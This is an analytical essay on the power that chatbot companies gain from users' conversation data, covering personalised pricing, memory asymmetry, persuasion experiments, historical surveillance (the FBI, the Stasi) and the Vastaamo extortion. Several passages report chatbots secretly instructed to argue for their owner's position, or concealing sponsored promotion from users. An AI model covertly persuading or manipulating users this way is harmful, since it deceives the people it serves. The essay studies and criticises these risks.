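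An employer could also use such readings in pay negotiations, for instance by identifying people who stay attentive on long shifts without extra pay. The products show that employers can collect this data, but sales figures for headbands don't establish whether any employer has used it to lower wages.

### An advantage in memory

A company can also gain an advantage from remembering what a customer has forgotten. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) defines this asymmetry as the imbalance that arises when one side of a relationship can record, keep, search and combine their shared history far better than the other. Unlike in the usual case of hidden information, both sides were present for the events. Dorri and Zwick argue that people ordinarily forget much of what others did and said, which makes it easier to forgive and to change.

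Dorri and Zwick describe four ways in which better memory turns into power:

- Strategic memory deployment is choosing which past episodes to bring up. An assistant could remind the woman that she felt better after her last holiday, just as it offers her another, and leave out that she worried about the cost.
- Narrative control is the ability to settle what happened. If she disputes a refused loan or a change to her subscription, the company can quote its logs while she has only her recollection.
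- Dependence asymmetry develops when she relies on the assistant to keep track of her plans and promises, while the company can manage perfectly well without her memory. It grows if she cannot take the record with her to a rival.
- Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual build-up of a map of her fears, temptations and money troubles. Each conversation may add a little to what the company knows about where she is easiest to influence.

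Dorri and Zwick report no experiment but offer propositions for others to test. One is that people benefit from an assistant with a moderate memory but become anxious and censor themselves when it remembers everything for years. They suggest comparing assistants that keep conversations for 30 days with ones that keep them for two years.

Some of the four mechanisms have more support than others. Dependence is a form of the lock-in that already discourages people from changing chatbots. Narrative control seems less likely with ChatGPT than with a bank's recorded phone calls, because users can reread their chats. They cannot, however, see everything the company has inferred from those chats. Vulnerability accumulation depends on whether old disclosures help predict what will sway someone now. A record of a particular debt probably does, but adding more text improves personality estimates only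 slightly, which suggests that years of ordinary conversation may add little.

### Who gains and who loses

Personalised pricing takes the most from customers willing to pay the most, and it can help those willing to pay the least. In the app example, a customer willing to pay 90 keeps 40 under the single price, while one willing to pay 30 is priced out. With four groups, the first customer pays 75 and keeps 15, and the second pays 25 and keeps 5. If willingness to pay rises with income, this narrows the gap between rich and poor customers, even though customers as a whole keep less.

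People may be willing to pay a lot because they have no alternative. Consumer Reports interviewed Gretchen Forsyth, a 75-year-old woman near Las Vegas who is legally blind and relies on ride-hailing to get to shops and doctors. An algorithm that estimated her willingness to pay might produce the same figure for her as for a rich tourist. Consumer Reports also mentions a Chicago study that found higher fares for trips linked to poorer and nonwhite neighbourhoods. Lyft calls the study deeply flawed because it relied on the makeup of neighbourhoods. Personalised pricing may therefore lower prices for poorer people, depending on whether the data reflect their lack of money or their lack of options.

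Personalised pricing usually benefits owners more than customers. In the app example, the seller gets two thirds of the total gains under a single price, still two thirds when it knows which half each person is in, 79% when it knows the quarter, and all of them when it knows each valuation. According to the FTC, the limited research suggests that personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some consumers and hurts others, and is less likely to benefit consumers as it becomes more sophisticated. Higher profits go to shareholders, and the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold. A poor customer may therefore gain from a personalised discount while the gap between her and the company's owners widens.

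Competition can offset much of this harm. If a second company sold an identical app that also cost nothing to supply, the two would undercut each other until the price was close to zero, and knowing how much each customer would pay would be useless. Most rivals sell something slightly different, so they protect customers less. Suppose the woman values a ride with one company at $80 and a ride with its rival at $60, and that rides cost nothing to provide. If both companies know this, the rival will cut its price to as low as zero to win her, so the first can charge her no more than $20, leaving her $60 better off.

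If only the first company knows, the rival has to post one price for everybody, say $30, and cannot lower it just for her. Buying from the rival would leave her $30 better off, so the first company can charge her up to $50, and her gain is then half what it was when both companies knew her valuations. The FTC cites a 2024 paper by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou with a similar result, that consumers can be worse off when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can. A seller with exclusive data may therefore harm customers more than several sellers with the same data would. Sharing the data with rivals would protect her from high prices, but more companies would then know what she had told one of them.

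## Advantage in persuasion

A company that knows its customers may be able to change what they want, believe or vote for, as well as what they pay. In experiments, AI systems persuade people in text conversations better than professional persuaders do, but information about the particular person makes them only slightly more persuasive. A large store of conversations may be more useful for learning about people in general than about particular individuals.

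### How persuasive chatbots are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which an AI or a person tried to change their minds. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

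Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI by 21.3p.

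The AI won mainly by supplying more material, which requires no knowledge of the listener. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

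Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and received the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot's owner secretly instructs it to argue a case during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation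 at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point. The uncertainty range was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. A single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a three-question scale, the hidden argument had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

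The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. The researchers had chosen the topic because it touches on work and money, and partway through they added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. The lack of openings was only part of the problem, since users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

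*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, which limits what we can conclude from this result about persuasion outside a survey. There, a campaign can buy an audience for its advertisement, but a chatbot has to wait for someone to bring up the subject or risk annoying them by raising it.

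### What knowing the person adds

To measure what personalisation adds, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a generic one from the same persuader. Suppose a generic message moves opinion by 8 points, a tailored one by 9, and one tailored to the wrong kind of person by 6. Personalisation adds 1 point. Comparing the tailored message with no message would give 9 points, and comparing it with the mismatched message would give 3. Well-known claims about targeting often rest on a different comparison from the tailored-versus-generic one.

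Much of the public worry began with Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and marketed its ability to target voters by personality. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how the firm made many versions of political advertisements for the 2016 US presidential election. In one example, the Trump campaign divided visitors to YouTube's home page by location and showed those in areas with many likely supporters a triumphant picture of Trump and help with finding their polling station. This required only a rough location, not a psychological profile. The firm also had a commercial reason to exaggerate its influence, and a description of who saw which advertisement does not show that anyone voted differently.

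In a 2017 study of psychological targeting, Sandra Matz and co-authors reported that Facebook advertisements matched to users' personalities sold more than mismatched or ordinary ones. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matz and others later found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or politics seemed more persuasive and increased how much they were willing to pay or donate.

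In 2025 Francesco Salvi and co-authors published an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than the odds for a human without that information. Starting from an even chance, that increase gives a probability of 64.4% (1.812/2.812), the other figure writers often quote. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as evidence that personalisation is decisive. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information available to it, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

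*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of personalisation alone, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers trained models on this information plus nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an untailored effect of 8.5, an increase of about a twentieth, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

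*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether charity appeals raise more money when they are tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Americans read short appeals from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average and each generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The results may have differed because the second experiment used new human writers who addressed people like themselves.

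Caffier and colleagues also showed people appeals written for someone with the opposite traits. For example, an older religious conservative man might read one meant for a young secular liberal woman. In the second experiment, readers rated AI-written appeals 4.94 out of 7 when generic, 4.93 when correctly tailored and 4.55 when tailored to the wrong person. Tailoring in this experiment didn't improve ratings even when it was correct, and it lowered them when it was wrong. This is a problem for a company that guesses people's traits from their chats, since some of its guesses will be wrong.

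| Experiment | People | What the persuader knew | Effect of personalisation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and co-authors | 900 | Demographic details | Not isolated by the figures usually quoted |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 in all tests | Existing opinion and reasons; in some tests also nine personal facts | 0.43 points, added to 8.5 |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | 658 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | No detectable gain in donations |
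| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 642 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus, against 11.1% |

Tailoring sometimes makes people less receptive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) placed 407 people in a fictional situation about which they had no prior opinions, and the most persuasive assistant was neutral and did not refer to their interests or background. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. After the first day, users of both personalised versions were less inclined to follow the advice, though the gap narrowed later. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to use on the first day, so its instructions to sound personal may have caused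 the difference.

Akbulut and colleagues found no sign that personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. However, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the version that had memory. If this exploratory result holds up, memory may help a company more in collecting data than in persuading people.

One possible reason profiles add so little is that a conversation already adapts to the person. Someone who thinks a policy is too expensive will usually say so, and the chatbot can then answer that objection without looking up anything about her. A profile would help more if it revealed a concern she would never raise.

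The evidence has gaps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalisation, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the findings as divided. Most experiments gave the persuader only a few facts about each person, far less than two years of personal conversations would provide. Richer histories do help models predict which arguments will persuade someone. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit users' past activity for material relevant to an argument, which raised a model's F1 score on this task from 33% to 47%. But predicting which existing argument will work is easier than writing a more persuasive one.

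Individual data could also help a persuader choose whom to approach. A campaign with time for 10,000 conversations would rather talk to undecided voters in a close district than to its own supporters. Experiments that assign messages at random don't vary who is approached, so they cannot measure the value of this choice. Location, party and voting record may provide much of that value, and campaigns in many places have had that information for years.

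### What a store of conversations teaches about everyone

A company can learn how to persuade one person by studying conversations with others. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations and measurements of how far each had changed the participant's opinion. The model learned to predict the change in opinion at each turn. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

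| Change to the AI | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 8.5 points | 0.43 points |
| Reward model, two open models | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

On the open models, the gain was more than five times the gain from personalisation. The reward model worked without a profile of the new person, so someone who had never shared any data would have been just as exposed. This is the strongest reason to think a vast store of data could matter for persuasion even if individual profiles add little.

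A large chatbot company has far more conversations than the researchers did. At one conversation per user per week, ChatGPT would collect another 56,283 conversations about every 28 seconds. But ordinary conversations don't measure what the user believed before and after, so the company would have to survey its users or find a substitute. For sales, a substitute already exists, because advertisers may tell OpenAI what a user has bought. This would make a chatbot easier to train to sell than to change votes, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to do either.

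Scale also lets a company detect effects too small for academics to see. With 2,566 people, Velez and colleagues had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points on the basic income question. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so an experiment with 1,600 times as many, about 4.1 million, would cut it by a factor of 40, to 0.034 points. A service with a hundred million users could run many such tests at once, keep the wordings that each gained a tenth of a point, and combine them.

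Such gains might not accumulate, however. The reward model helped leading commercial models only slightly, perhaps because their replies varied less, leaving it less to choose from. Training open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no detectable gain. It is unclear whether 50 million conversations would be much better than 50,000.

### A small effect and a close vote

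Suppose 100 million people vote in a referendum and 30% of them use a chatbot whose owner favours one side. If the chatbot persuades 1% of these users to switch to the owner's side, that side gains 300,000 votes and the other loses 300,000. The gap therefore changes by 600,000 votes, or 0.6% of the total. In general, the gap changes by 2*ue* as a share of all votes, where *u* is the share of voters who use the chatbot and *e* is the share of those users who switch. A 0.6% change would reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%, but not one of 51% to 49%.

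The 1% in this example matches the estimate from Velez and colleagues. Their margin of error runs from a 1-point shift in the wrong direction to a 2.2-point gain in the gap. Their question resembled a referendum because they counted support for the payment as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against. They expected smaller effects on divisive issues and in prominent elections.

Changing someone's opinion about a policy doesn't necessarily change their vote. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 still opposes it. Even people who come to support it may choose a candidate for other reasons, such as party loyalty or the economy. If one in ten of the 300,000 also switched candidates, the gap between the candidates would change by 60,000 votes, or 0.06%. Experiments have also shifted candidate preferences, though apparently by less. PsyPost's *AI can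 change political opinions* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

The effect on an election also depends on timing, because persuasion fades, and on how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude during a week in September 2026. Users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only 0.01%. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than average, and their opinions tend to be harder to change. But many elections are decided in a few districts or states, where far fewer than 300,000 switches could be enough.

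### The claim that mass manipulation is already possible

Some people who worry about advanced AI make a much stronger claim, that technology companies already have enough behavioural data to manipulate people on a mass scale. They argue that a social network's software can try combinations of posts on millions of people and show the successful ones more often, even if nobody understands why they work. With billions of hours of records, even a slight pause in scrolling becomes a useful signal. Human minds share weaknesses, so a large enough search should find some of them. One suggested method is to discredit an idea by showing it mainly in posts by people the audience looks down on. Intelligence agencies would want such methods and keep them secret.

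Large platforms can measure tiny effects in experiments, but it is unproven that this gives them an advantage in persuasion. Critics point out that no leak has revealed a method of persuasion clearly better than those of ordinary politicians and advertisers, and that the platforms' visible attempts to influence opinion have been clumsy. Trump's victory in 2016 is hard to explain if largely left-leaning technology companies could steer voters at will. Maximising the time people spend on an app is also a different task from changing their politics.

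Defenders of the claim answer that users would see only the clumsy attempts, because the software would drop any method that made people suspicious enough to leave. This could be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since success and failure would look the same from outside. Another reply is that demagogues have moved crowds for a century with simple, repeated messages. That supports the fear of mass manipulation but weakens its link to data, because those methods needed no records of individual minds.

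A related argument is that privacy can protect people against future AI systems. A system could deceive people more effectively with an accurate simulation of each of them, so people should start now to limit the data available for building such simulations. They could use encrypted services whose operators cannot read the contents, and run AI models on their own devices. On this view, people concerned about AI have neglected a fairly simple way to gain time.

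The main objection is that each additional message tends to reveal less. If what a system learns about someone grew with the logarithm of the number of her messages, for example, it would learn about 92% as much from the first 5,000 as from all 10,000, so encrypting the second half would withhold only about 8%. Critics add that public posts alone may reveal enough, and that a general model built from other people's data would be effective on her anyway. Privacy advocates concede much of this and hope to slow the flow of data rather than stop it. At least one advocate had cited Cambridge Analytica as a proven case of mass influence, but withdrew the example when a reader challenged it.

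In the donated ChatGPT histories, additional data revealed less and less about people's basic traits but kept revealing new facts about their lives. The woman could therefore still keep a divorce next year out of the record by encrypting her messages now. Old data also go out of date as people change their minds.

### Rivals, detection and lost trust

Competing persuaders can cancel one another out. If a chatbot with 30 million voting users favours one candidate and an equally persuasive one with 20 million favours the other, the net effect is the same as that of a single chatbot with 10 million. Rivals may not need a large store of data to compete. In the 2025 experiments, the reward model raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that cheap persuasion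 could also help small charities and grassroots groups. But they add that even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies supplying them would keep an advantage, because those companies could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

Competition between chatbot companies does not protect users from persuasion when the companies want the same thing. For example, they might all oppose a tax on AI. Even when the companies disagree, a person who relies on one assistant would hear its arguments far more often than those of its rivals.

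Crude attempts at persuasion are easy to detect. In May 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and users noticed at once. Users rated even the restrained chatbot built by Velez and colleagues as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They did not use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

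Hiding the intent to persuade can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot that freely promoted sponsored products got about 61% of people to choose one. When the researchers told it to conceal its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%. Telling people about the promotion and labelling the products lowered the original 61% only to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Openly sponsored persuasion may therefore be more profitable than secret persuasion, and a "Sponsored" label may do little to protect customers.

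Political evidence suggests that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces persuasion more than telling them a message came from an AI. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that labeling policy messages as AI-generated made no difference to their persuasiveness in an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that persuasion fell when people learned that the chatbot intended to persuade them.

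Distrust could still limit campaigns that use AI openly. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research measures changes in attitude and ignores whether people regard such outreach as legitimate. A campaign might change a voter's mind but lose her goodwill. A chatbot company risks losing a customer if its chatbot is biased, but she may tolerate some bias before leaving if the assistant holds two years of her medical and family history.

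Outside researchers could look for secret persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes. Personalisation would make these audits harder. An auditor with a new account would not see what the chatbot writes to someone who has used it for two years, and a company could limit its persuasion to users whose profiles suggest that they won't notice or complain. No experiment has tested this use of profiles, but it would require only a rough ranking of users, which digital twins can already provide to a limited degree.

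## Secrets, exposure and self-censorship

Someone who resists persuasion may still give in to a threat. Anyone who holds damaging records about a person can threaten to release them, and people who know such records exist may become more careful about what they say and do even if no one has threatened them. There is good historical evidence of both effects. No large AI company is known to have blackmailed a user with their conversations, but courts, police, buyers and thieves can also obtain the data a company stores.

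### When a threat works

A blackmailer needs a damaging record and a way to release it. His victim must also believe that he will release it if she refuses and keep quiet if she complies. Suppose a thief has the messages in which the woman asked ChatGPT about leaving her husband, and she would lose $10,000 in the divorce if her husband saw them. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the thief will send them to her husband if she refuses to pay, and a 40% chance that he will send them even if she pays, because he can keep a copy. Paying reduces her expected loss from $6,000 to $4,000, so the most she should pay is $2,000. In general, the most she should pay is (*q* − *r*)*L*, where *L* is her loss from exposure, *q* is the chance of exposure if she refuses and *r* is the chance if she pays.

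A general model of people is almost useless for coercing someone. It might estimate that 5% of people like the target are hiding a debt, but a blackmailer needs the message in which the target admits to one. Coercion therefore depends on individual profiles, especially their records of particular events.

Coercion can also matter most when it affects very few people. If a bill is about to fail by 49 votes to 51, someone who can coerce two legislators can pass it. A judge hearing a merger case, an editor with a damaging story or an employee about to report a crime may be just as important. By comparison, the chatbot in the earlier referendum example changed the margin by only 0.6% of the vote.

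The more data a company holds, the more likely it is to have damaging information about someone whose decisions matter to it. Suppose ten legislators are undecided and each has a 5% chance of having typed something ruinous into a chatbot. A company that holds all ten histories has about a 40% chance of finding at least one such message (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If each legislator had only a one in four chance of using that company's chatbot, the figure would be about 12%. If the company keeps old conversations, it also doesn't need to know in advance who will become important, because it can later look up what a judge typed as a student.

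### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972. According to LexisNexis, he kept an Official and Confidential File in his own office to keep sensitive papers out of the Bureau's central records, where Congress could have subpoenaed them and senior officials could have reviewed them. Time's *FBI* reported that his records covered the drinking habits and personal lives of several Supreme Court justices. His secretary, Helen Gandy, testified that after he died she had the papers at his house burned or shredded. She described them as mostly personal letters, but nobody can check this because the papers were destroyed.

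Much of what is known about the political use of FBI files comes from the Church Committee, which investigated US intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976. The committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* found that many in Congress believed, correctly, that the Bureau held derogatory information on politicians and critics. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that public men could lose their freedom as effectively "by the fear of surveillance as by the fact of surveillance." A politician who believed that the Bureau had a file on him might avoid criticising it even if no one had threatened him.

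Presidents' aides could ask for a "name check", a search of existing files on a person. After seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam in 1967, the Johnson White House asked for and received a memorandum on each of them. One entry recorded that Senator Clark had called the FBI a major threat to the country. Aides also requested checks on journalists and on ordinary citizens who had sent telegrams against the war. The committee considered these checks especially damaging because nobody verified allegations that had sat in the files for years. Time reported that when the FBI checked 15 of Senator Barry Goldwater's staff during the 1964 election campaign, it found that one had committed a traffic violation and another had been involved in a love affair.

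A government could also benefit from private knowledge without threatening anyone. In 1961 and 1962 the FBI tapped the phones of people lobbying on a sugar import bill, and hid a microphone in a New York hotel room where the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee was meeting foreign officials. The Kennedy administration learned, for example, which members of the House committee a lobbyist thought he could still win over. The Bureau later judged that the taps had "contributed heavily" to the administration's success in getting the law it wanted.

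Most of the committee's examples show the FBI doing favours for presidents and reporting on their critics, so the evidence of blackmail is weaker than Hoover's reputation suggests. The FBI came closest to blackmail in its campaign against Martin Luther King. In 1964 it sent him recordings from bugged hotel rooms and an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself. King carried on with his work, and journalists did not publish the material the Bureau offered them about his private life, so it gave the FBI little leverage over him.

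### What Stasi surveillance cost

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, watched the country's whole population. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. It preferred quiet penalties to arrests. A student it suspected of disloyalty might not get a university place, and a worker might never get promoted.

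A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched places could mislead, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) instead compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Berlin set almost all East German policy centrally, but each Stasi district office decided how heavily to spy. The paper also predicts each county's density of informers from the average density in the other counties in its district, and uses only the differences that this average explains. This removes local reasons for recruiting more informers in one county than in the next.

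They combined these figures with a survey that had followed East Germans since 1990, and grouped respondents by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people. The table gives the estimated effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people, which is one standard deviation.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
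| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Political interest | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Monthly income of people in work | −€84 |
| Share of time unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | −1.6 percentage points |

The fall in trust would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and the fall in political interest would move her to about the 40th. Effects on political engagement appeared immediately after reunification, while those on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues think that lost trust led people to invest less in education, which lowered their earnings. They published a peer-reviewed version in 2021 with the same main conclusions.

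The result for trust depends heavily on the method. Across all counties, people in places with more informers were slightly more trusting, and the relationship reversed only in comparisons between neighbouring counties. Those neighbouring counties had not differed systematically in turnout, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s, which supports comparing them. The effects became smaller over time and were weaker in people born from 1974 onwards. Because every county had informers, the study cannot measure the harm of surveillance compared with no surveillance.

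The estimates don't apply to chatbots. A Stasi informer might be a friend, and the state that received his report could ruin a career. A chatbot company has much narrower powers over its users. But the study shows that surveillance can discourage people from taking part in politics for years after it ends.

### What people hold back

Researchers could measure self-censorship online after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from Google, Facebook and other companies. Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on topics connected with terrorism before and after the news, and found a drop of about a fifth. He found no similar drop for comparison articles, though interest in terrorism could have fallen for other reasons. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought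 might get them into trouble with the US government. People who stopped reading about terrorism were giving up information they could legally see.

Chatbot users seem to hold back less. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathic. One had talked to it at length about grieving for their father, who had died that year. Most did nothing to protect their privacy, but a few used only text because they thought they would get carried away in a voice conversation and reveal too much.

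People are more protective of their records from elsewhere. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. People may act differently when an app asks for permission than they say they would in a survey. Still, the contrast suggests that a company may learn more by offering a sympathetic conversation than by asking for a person's files.

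*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The women worried about surveillance and prosecution, but many did not know or misunderstood how the companies handled their data. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, does not protect health information typed into a general-purpose chatbot. A woman may therefore have to give up useful advice to avoid the risk of creating evidence that might be used against her.

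None of these studies counts the questions people decided not to ask, which don't appear in chat logs. Dorri and Zwick's proposed comparison of short and long memories could help estimate how many there are.

### The Vastaamo extortion

The clearest case of extortion with mental-health records comes from Finland. According to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026), the courts found that Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the systems of the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo in November 2018 and downloaded its patient database. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that the extortionist demanded money first from the company, in 2020, and then from patients. More than 24,000 people reported receiving demands. Many refused to pay, and therapy notes appeared online. The database covered about 33,000 patients, including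 children and people in treatment for severe trauma.

MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, reports that the first court sentenced Kivimäki, who has always denied the crime, to six years and three months in prison. Prosecutors had sought the maximum of seven years. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal raised the sentence to six years and eleven months, one month below the maximum because he had agreed to compensate some of the victims. The Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal in July, which made the conviction final. By then he had been free for ten months, since he had served most of the sentence in custody, and police issued a wanted notice. His lawyer believed that he was abroad. Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026) reports that a court had raised the compensation of 11 victims the month before.

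The Stasi needed 142,000 informers to collect its secrets, but a single intruder could copy Vastaamo's therapy records. If the same patients had seen hundreds of independent therapists who kept separate records, he would have had to break in hundreds of times. A central store therefore gives power to its owner and to anyone who steals it. A thief has no customers or share price to protect, so his threat to publish is more credible than a company's would be.

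Employees can also steal data. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had used the access his job gave him to look up the account details of the kingdom's critics.

### Other ways into a company's records

Courts can make a company keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts and applied to new chats until late September. The same judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The users had no part in the dispute, and removing names gives them only limited protection, as Zaman and Garimella's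 tests showed.

Police usually want one person's records. In October 2025 Forbes reported that investigators in a child-abuse case had used a search warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts, the first known American warrant of its kind. OpenAI counted 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, very few for a service of its size. But each successful request can give the authorities a profile of someone they have chosen, who may not find out until much later. Intelligence agencies can also compel companies to hand over data in secret, as Snowden's documents showed.

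Governments can also buy data. A report released in 2023 by the US Director of National Intelligence acknowledged that agencies buy commercially available personal information, and warned that in the wrong hands it could help people blackmail or shame others. In 2021, a senior official of the American Catholic bishops' conference resigned after a newsletter obtained commercial app data and linked his phone to a gay dating app. The data came from the ordinary trade in advertising information, which is now much larger than any trade in chat logs.

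A company can also fail and sell its records. 23andMe, which had tested the DNA of more than 15 million people, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked it to delete their data. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for most of the business, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won it for $305 million. DNA reveals little about what someone thinks, but customers had also answered questions about their health and habits. The buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policy. A buyer of a failed chatbot company might do the same, but a company that users had not chosen would still hold their secrets.

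### Would a large company risk it?

Open blackmail would be a crime, and customers would probably leave a chatbot company that practised it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 5% chance of being caught if it blackmails a legislator, and would lose a tenth of its value if caught. The expected loss is $5 billion, in addition to the risk of prison for those involved. Hardly any single vote is worth that much, and the company can legally hire lobbyists instead.

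That calculation changes if discovery becomes less likely. At ten minutes each, reading 100 million people's chat histories would take more than 8,000 working years, so a company would need a great many employees to search them by hand. If 50 people knew about a scheme and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of them did. With two people, the chance would be about 4%. If a language model did the reading, an executive with access to the data might need only one accomplice, or none.

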